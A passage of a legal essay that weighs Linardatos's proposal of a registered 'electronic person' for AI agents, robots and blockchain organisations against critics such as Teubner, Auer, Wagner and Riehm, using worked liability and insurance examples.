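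He first tries to fit these organisations into existing law. If 5,000 strangers buy voting tokens in a DAO that invests in start-ups, German company law could treat them as partners, and each might then be personally liable for its debts. Linardatos objects that the partnership agreement and the common purpose would be fictions. He also tests the idea against several principles of partnership law. One is that partners manage their own affairs, but he points out that members of a blockchain network depend on third parties.

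He sees more advantages in treating the participants as something like co-owners who each hold a fraction of the assets, but he also finds possible weaknesses in this. A third option is to treat their contributions as a special kind of financing in return for a share of the profits.

Linardatos proposes a blockchain-based legal subject that needs a state permit. It would have representatives and administrators like any other electronic person. He excludes "Willküraktanten" (arbitrary actants), and the index refers at the same point to accidental formations. A group of people who happen to use the same payment network would presumably not become a legal person just because the software connects them.

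The permit is harder to enforce for code that runs on thousands of computers in many countries than for robots. A city can stop an unregistered delivery robot on the pavement, but the code will keep running without a German permit. The incentive to apply would have to come from the benefits, above all that participants no longer risk personal liability.

### Model, copy or deployment?

AI agents are the hardest test for the identification rule. Linardatos wrote in 2021, before today's agents existed, so the following example is not his. In October 2026, CNN reported that about 950 agents, all running on Anthropic's AI model Claude, had searched DNA databases together for 21 hours. Suppose similar agents buy laboratory supplies during such a search and order €80,000 worth of the wrong chemicals. The register could list the model, each copy of it, or the deployment, meaning all the agents,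 tools and accounts that one operator runs for one purpose.

Registering the model would be simple, since only a few are widely used. But a general-purpose model has no purpose that its developer could usefully publish, and one fund would have to cover a hospital's scheduling errors, a trader's losses and the wrong chemicals. If the buyer's and seller's agents both ran on Claude, the same legal person would be negotiating a contract with itself, and section 181 of the German Civil Code generally prohibits an agent from representing both sides. Downloadable models would be a further problem, because anyone can run an identical copy without the developer's knowledge.

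Registering each copy would avoid these problems but create worse ones. The search would need 950 entries, each with its own purpose and funds, for less than a day's work. If an entry cost €500, the total would be €475,000. By the time the laboratory noticed the wrong delivery, the copy that ordered it would no longer exist. That copy might also have relied on a list from a second copy, which had misread a message from a third. The laboratory would then have to find out which of the 950 copies had made the mistake, although an electronic person is supposed to spare it that work.

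The deployment is the best candidate. It has a purpose, a budget and an operator with an address, and it stays the same if the operator starts 50 more copies or replaces the model. All its agents could sign orders with keys linked to a single register number. A deployment also fits the broader definition of an electronic person as an arrangement around a technical system. Hawighorst limits possible legal subjects further, to autonomous AI in the "front end", where it deals with other people. Agents that place orders would then need an entry, unlike those that only read databases.

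The two-stage procedure could be adapted to this solution. The authority could examine a model once, and the register could then list each deployment, just as an authority approves a type of car and each vehicle gets its own number plate. But the operator decides where a deployment begins and ends. It could divide one large deployment into 50 small ones, each with the minimum fund, so that a large claim would empty only one of those funds. The authority would need the power to treat the small deployments as a single person, and the size of the fund would have to depend on how much the agents can spend or how much damage they can do.

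## How does his proposal stand up against Teubner, Wagner, Zech and other critics?

Gunther Teubner argued in a 2018 article on digital legal subjects that a software agent needs only enough legal capacity to represent its user. Linardatos also requires a permit, a register entry and a fund. He cites Teubner's article at the start of his book and agrees that lawmakers can attribute capacity to a machine without pretending that it is human.

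### An agent without money

Auer (2019) reports in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* ("Software Agents with Legal Capacity") that Teubner wants to close what he calls a constantly growing responsibility gap. In Teubner's view, a program qualifies for partial legal capacity once it decides under uncertainty, meaning that it chooses between alternatives by optimising several criteria and nobody can predict the choice. It needs no mind, feelings or consciousness. Teubner compares the program with a company, which he regards as a chain of messages rather than a group of people.

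In contract law, the program's declarations would then bind its user, as a human agent's would. If the program performed a contract badly, the user would be liable as if an employee had made the mistake. According to Müller, Teubner thinks that this is possible without a new statute, because German courts have recognised the legal capacity of other entities without one. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a civil-law partnership can hold rights, and it later accepted the same for the owners of flats in one building. It refused to do so for heirs who share an estate, because their association has no organs to act for it and exists only until they divide the property.

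A purchasing program meets this standard poorly, since it has no organs either and may run for only an afternoon. An electronic person with a published purpose, a representative and a register entry would meet it better. Müller nevertheless follows Teubner and derives the program's capacity from section 164 of the Civil Code, the basic rule on agency.

Suppose a delivery company allows its purchasing program to spend €5,000, and the program orders diesel for €15,000. If the order does not bind the company, the supplier's claim against the program under section 179 is worthless, because the program has no money. Thomas Riehm raises this objection to partial capacity in his 2020 article "Nein zur ePerson!" ("No to the ePerson!"), as Müller reports. A registered electronic person could pay the supplier from its fund. But under the contract rules Linardatos proposes, a business generally bears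 the risk of orders it did not foresee, so the supplier could claim the price from the company. Linardatos therefore achieves Teubner's aim for an ordinary purchasing program without giving the program any capacity. A register entry and a fund add something only when the order cannot be attributed to a particular company.

Marietta Auer, a private-law scholar and legal theorist, considers partial capacity neither necessary nor suitable. She was responding to Teubner, two years before Linardatos published his book. She argues that agency law exists to manage the conflict between a principal and an agent with its own interests, and that the threat of personal liability deters human agents from exceeding their authority but does not deter a program. Auer adds that a developer who can make a program take account of future liability can also make it stay within its authority.

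This is a serious problem for Teubner's analogy but a smaller one for Linardatos. He discusses incentives for machines that help to perform a contract under a heading that says anthropomorphic incentives are unnecessary. His book's index links this passage to reward functions, the scores developers use to train some systems. He also gives little weight to whether a company can recover its losses from the helper. The people who train, use and fund the machine can respond to incentives even if the machine cannot.

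Auer also disputes that there is a gap to close, because compensation is the exception in private law and most accidental losses stay with the person who suffers them. An accident with a software agent that leaves someone without a claim therefore doesn't show that the law has failed. She expects lawyers to develop stricter duties of care and to shift the burden of proof. She also points out that product liability works the same way whatever the manufacturer's legal form, so collective responsibility does not require a new legal subject.

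Linardatos can answer the first part of this argument. One of his criteria for strict liability is whether the people at risk can avoid the danger. A pedestrian can't avoid delivery robots on the pavement, whereas an investor can decide not to use an advisory program. This is a reason to compensate the pedestrian, but it doesn't determine whether the operator or an electronic person should pay. Auer is right on that point, and Linardatos needs his economic argument to justify a new legal subject.

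Some of her other objections don't apply to Linardatos's argument. She mocks the idea that whatever communicates must have rights, since ecosystems would then have them too. She says she would sooner give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats. Linardatos bases his argument on what a legal subject would do for liability and company law, so he doesn't have to show that software communicates.

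### One new person or three kinds of liability?

Teubner also identified association risk and network risk in 2018, but he called them very uncertain ground. He and Anna Beckers, a professor of private law at Maastricht, have since proposed a separate liability regime for each of the three risks in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* ("Digital Actants, Hybrids, Swarms", 2024).

The first regime covers a program that acts as an assistant. If it causes harm through its own decision, and nobody involved was careless, its user alone is liable, to the same extent as for a human assistant. Ochs's review of the book, *Anna Beckers / Gunther Teubner, Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2025), explains the other two. People and programs that work together too closely to separate, as in computer-assisted journalism, form a "hybrid". A victim can claim the whole loss from any participant, who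 then recovers shares from the operators, owners, manufacturers and suppliers. For "swarms" of connected systems, such as trading programs that set off a stock market crash, the firms that create the risk would have to pay into a fund in advance and pay more after a disaster. A European authority would manage the money.

| Risk | Beckers and Teubner | Linardatos |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The user is liable as for a human assistant | Contract rules, product liability and strict liability for users |
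| Association | Any participant pays first and recovers shares; later, the hybrid becomes a legal person | An electronic person may be useful |
| Network | Compulsory fund for all firms that create the risk | An electronic person may be useful |

Beckers and Teubner criticise several reform proposals, including making the electronic person itself liable. According to a footnote by Müller, they dismissed this idea as an overshooting reaction in the 2022 English version of their book. Yet they want hybrids to become full legal persons eventually, and hybrids are one of the situations in which Linardatos sees room for an electronic person. Both books also use the phrase "one-stop shop".

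Beckers and Teubner differ from Linardatos mainly over who belongs to the new person. In the earlier example, an investment adviser and a program made a joint recommendation that cost a client her savings. Beckers and Teubner treat the adviser as part of the hybrid. Linardatos describes his legal subject as free of persons, so the adviser stays outside it and at most contributes to its fund. An electronic person that pays only for the program's mistakes would therefore not help the client, because she would again have to separate the two contributions. To help her, it would have to pay for the joint result, including the adviser's mistakes.

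The compulsory fund handles network risk better than a separate fund for each fleet. A single fleet's fund could pay only a fraction of the €10 million loss from the faulty update in the earlier example, whereas a pool of the owners of 10,000 robots could raise the full amount with a levy of €1,000 per robot. However, careful owners would then pay for a careless supplier unless the authority could recover the money. Such a pool doesn't require any machine to be a legal person.

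But the three regimes need boundaries between them. Suppose that a remote operator corrects a delivery robot's course, relying on a faulty signal from a traffic light, and the robot hits a pedestrian. The accident might fall under the regime for assistants, hybrids or swarms. Beckers and Teubner discuss how to separate the regimes and which takes priority, but the pedestrian may still have to argue in court about which one applies. The theory behind the boundaries is also uneven. Ochs, a sociologist who finds the book convincing overall, notes that it places the technology of swarms outside society, although its account of hybrids draws on a theory that rejects the division between technology and society.

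Beckers and Teubner object to schemes that treat the same algorithm differently in contract law and liability law, which they consider unequal treatment. They don't direct this objection at Linardatos, but it applies to his scheme. It isn't very damaging, because German law also treats children differently in the two areas. An eight-year-old generally needs her parents' consent to buy a bicycle, but she may be liable if she breaks a window.

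Jessica Hawighorst examines the argument that recognising the electronic person as a single new status would avoid *Insellösungen*, isolated solutions to individual problems. Linardatos's proposal offers only part of this benefit, because he solves most problems with separate rules about existing persons and uses the electronic person only for the rest.

### Does a limited fund make robots more dangerous?

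Of these scholars, Gerhard Wagner is the most sympathetic to Linardatos's proposal. Müller lists him among the supporters of legal capacity for digital agents. By Müller's account, Wagner argues in "Robot, Inc." (2019) that lawmakers may create new legal subjects whatever philosophers think of machines. He argues that a subject liable for a robot could bring the benefits and costs of using it back together, and could give claimants a single party to claim against when several connected systems are involved. Linardatos cites an earlier paper by Wagner, "Robot Liability", to support his own functional definition.

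Wagner also described the problem in a 2020 article in the journal *Versicherungsrecht*, which Beckers and Teubner quote. If a victim cannot prove that a company was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring a digital system, nobody is liable for its malfunction. (The new product liability law now gives the victim a better claim against the manufacturer if the system was defective.)

Wagner's support depends on his requirement of minimum assets or compulsory insurance. An example with invented figures shows why the amount matters. A fleet of robots causes one accident a year, with a loss of €100,000. Better sensors would cost €30,000 a year and prevent half of the accidents, saving €50,000 a year on average. Firms that pay for the whole loss will buy the sensors. But if they pay through an electronic person whose liability is capped at €40,000 per accident, the sensors save them only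 €20,000 a year, so they won't. Buying the sensors saves the firms money only if the cap is above €60,000.

Insurance has the same effect if the premium doesn't depend on safety. An insurer that covers every loss but charges all firms the same gives them no reason to spend €30,000 on sensors. If it cuts the premium for firms with sensors by the €50,000 it expects to save, they will buy them. Rules on the amount of cover protect victims, but prevention also depends on how insurers set premiums.

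A manufacturer that neither pays into the fund nor remains liable has little reason to improve its brakes, unless customers will pay more for them. Manufacturers would probably remain liable for defective products, however, because a German statute on electronic persons could not override the EU rules on manufacturers' liability. The risk of weaker incentives to prevent accidents is greater for operators and users, and for accidents that happen without any defect.

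Linardatos recognises the problem and ends his list of reasons for a new legal subject by saying that the electronic person is not a vehicle for shielding individual parties from liability. His history of juristic persons helps to explain this limit. It includes a section on their "forgotten" function of concentration, and the index lists the concentration of liability on the same pages as the limitation of liability. A legal person can collect claims in one place without capping them, and the one-stop shop only needs to collect them.

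The limit has a drawback, however. If the pedestrian can still sue each firm, her compensation is safe and the firms have a reason to take care. But the firms will then have the same disputes about their shares that the electronic person was supposed to prevent, which cost €30,000 per accident in the earlier example. If she can sue only the electronic person, the firms avoid that cost but are shielded from liability, which Linardatos rejects. A compromise would be to make the firms liable only for what the fund cannot pay. With a fund of €400,000, they would have to argue about their shares in about one year in 270.

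Firms can also shield themselves from liability without an electronic person. An operator can found a GmbH with €25,000 of share capital, let it run the robots and spend the capital. If the GmbH has no insurance or other assets, a pedestrian with a €100,000 claim against it may receive almost nothing. She would be better off with an electronic person that had a protected fund. The objection to shielding therefore supports requiring a large enough fund, and it applies equally to ordinary companies that run dangerous machines.

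This comparison raises the question of why the firms shouldn't simply use a company. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* ("Robots as Legal Subjects"), reject Christiane Wendehorst's proposal for an "E-GmbH" with a liability fund as a detour that would add problems of company law. They prefer the electronic person as a third category beside human beings and juristic persons. But they reject the E-GmbH too quickly. Four firms that know each other could already found a company for their fleet, and an E-GmbH would need only a few changes to a form that courts and insurers understand. A company is less suitable when the suppliers change constantly, since each would have to join or leave as a shareholder.

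### Would an insured operator be enough?

In Müller's account, Riehm sees the main purpose of legal persons as separating pools of assets, so that people can take useful risks without losing everything they own. A machine has no assets unless somebody provides them. Instead of requiring that, lawmakers could make users pay for the damage and require them to take out liability insurance.

For a robot fleet with one operator, strict liability for that operator is a better solution than an electronic person. An injured pedestrian can sue a defendant with money, and the firms don't need a permit or an administrator. Linardatos would probably agree, because he also proposes strict liability for users. He has to defend the electronic person with cases in which nobody is clearly the user, such as the shared delivery robot. Even then, lawmakers could require the firms to register one responsible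 operator, as they do for cars. The remaining advantage of an electronic person would be that the firms could settle among themselves more cheaply.

Herbert Zech, who supervised Müller's thesis, addressed the same subject in a report for the German Jurists' Forum, an association that debates law reform. Müller cites the report in support of insurance. He also places Zech among the scholars who oppose creating a new legal person by statute but accept at least partial recognition of digital agents under existing law. This puts Zech closer to Teubner than to Linardatos, but Müller's footnote covers four works together, so it is weak evidence of how much capacity Zech would grant.

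According to Forster and Rieder, Zech considered in a 2019 article whether to apply the strict liability of animal keepers to the users of AI, but rejected the idea, partly because private users have too little control over an AI system. Linardatos also criticises such analogies, but his argument from activity level works even when users have little control. The owner of a robot mower can't inspect its software but can decide whether it mows every day or once a week. Zech's point is stronger when users have little choice about how much they use a machine, as with a medical device that a patient needs all day.

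An insurer or a fund can also run out of money. Forster and Rieder, who support the electronic person, report the objection that a liability fund doesn't reliably protect victims against insolvency. They also mention that the AI that caused the harm may be impossible to locate, even with a register. An asset lock reduces the first problem, and registering whole deployments reduces the second, but a very large loss would still exceed the fund.

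### Does a legal person have to care about its survival?

Riehm's other main objection is that a machine lacks the will to survive. Müller remarks that Riehm gives no concrete evidence for calling such a will an unwritten premise of legal capacity. Linardatos cites Riehm's article as a clear plea against the electronic person.

German foundations count against the premise of Riehm's objection. A foundation does not fear bankruptcy, but its board members do, because they may be personally liable. An electronic person with a human administrator and contributors who can lose their money is in much the same position. The objection would succeed against an electronic person that nobody looks after and whose insurer charges a fixed premium.

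Konertz and Schönhof, whose argument Müller also summarises, require more than a will to survive and consider the ability to form a will essential. They add that a legal status of its own would bring no benefit, because people have to adapt the technology whenever a program is to do something new. This technical premise is out of date, since a single general-purpose model can now negotiate an order, answer a complaint and write software. Their objection about the will doesn't affect a purely functional subject, for the same reason that Gierke's doesn't.

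Hawighorst discusses these questions at much greater length than Linardatos. She examines whether sentience, interests, consciousness, reason and free will are grounds for moral status, and then how they bear on legal status. She also considers whether an AI system could have fundamental rights or commit crimes, and discusses limits such as the right to vote and the exercise of public authority. Linardatos can leave most of this aside because his electronic person exists to pay damages and keep contracts valid. But he therefore has to show a practical benefit in each case, which someone who believed that a machine deserved rights would not have to do.

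Hawighorst discusses misuse under the heading "(No) danger of misuse", which suggests that she does not regard it as a decisive objection. Linardatos, by contrast, limits what the electronic person may do, because firms might hide behind it.

Later authors have noticed his book but have not adopted its central proposal. Müller cites it as a detailed example of the demand for a new statutory person, but recognises digital agents under existing law instead. Beckers and Teubner thank Linardatos and Wagner, among about two dozen colleagues, for intensive discussions, but reject the electronic person for individual software agents.
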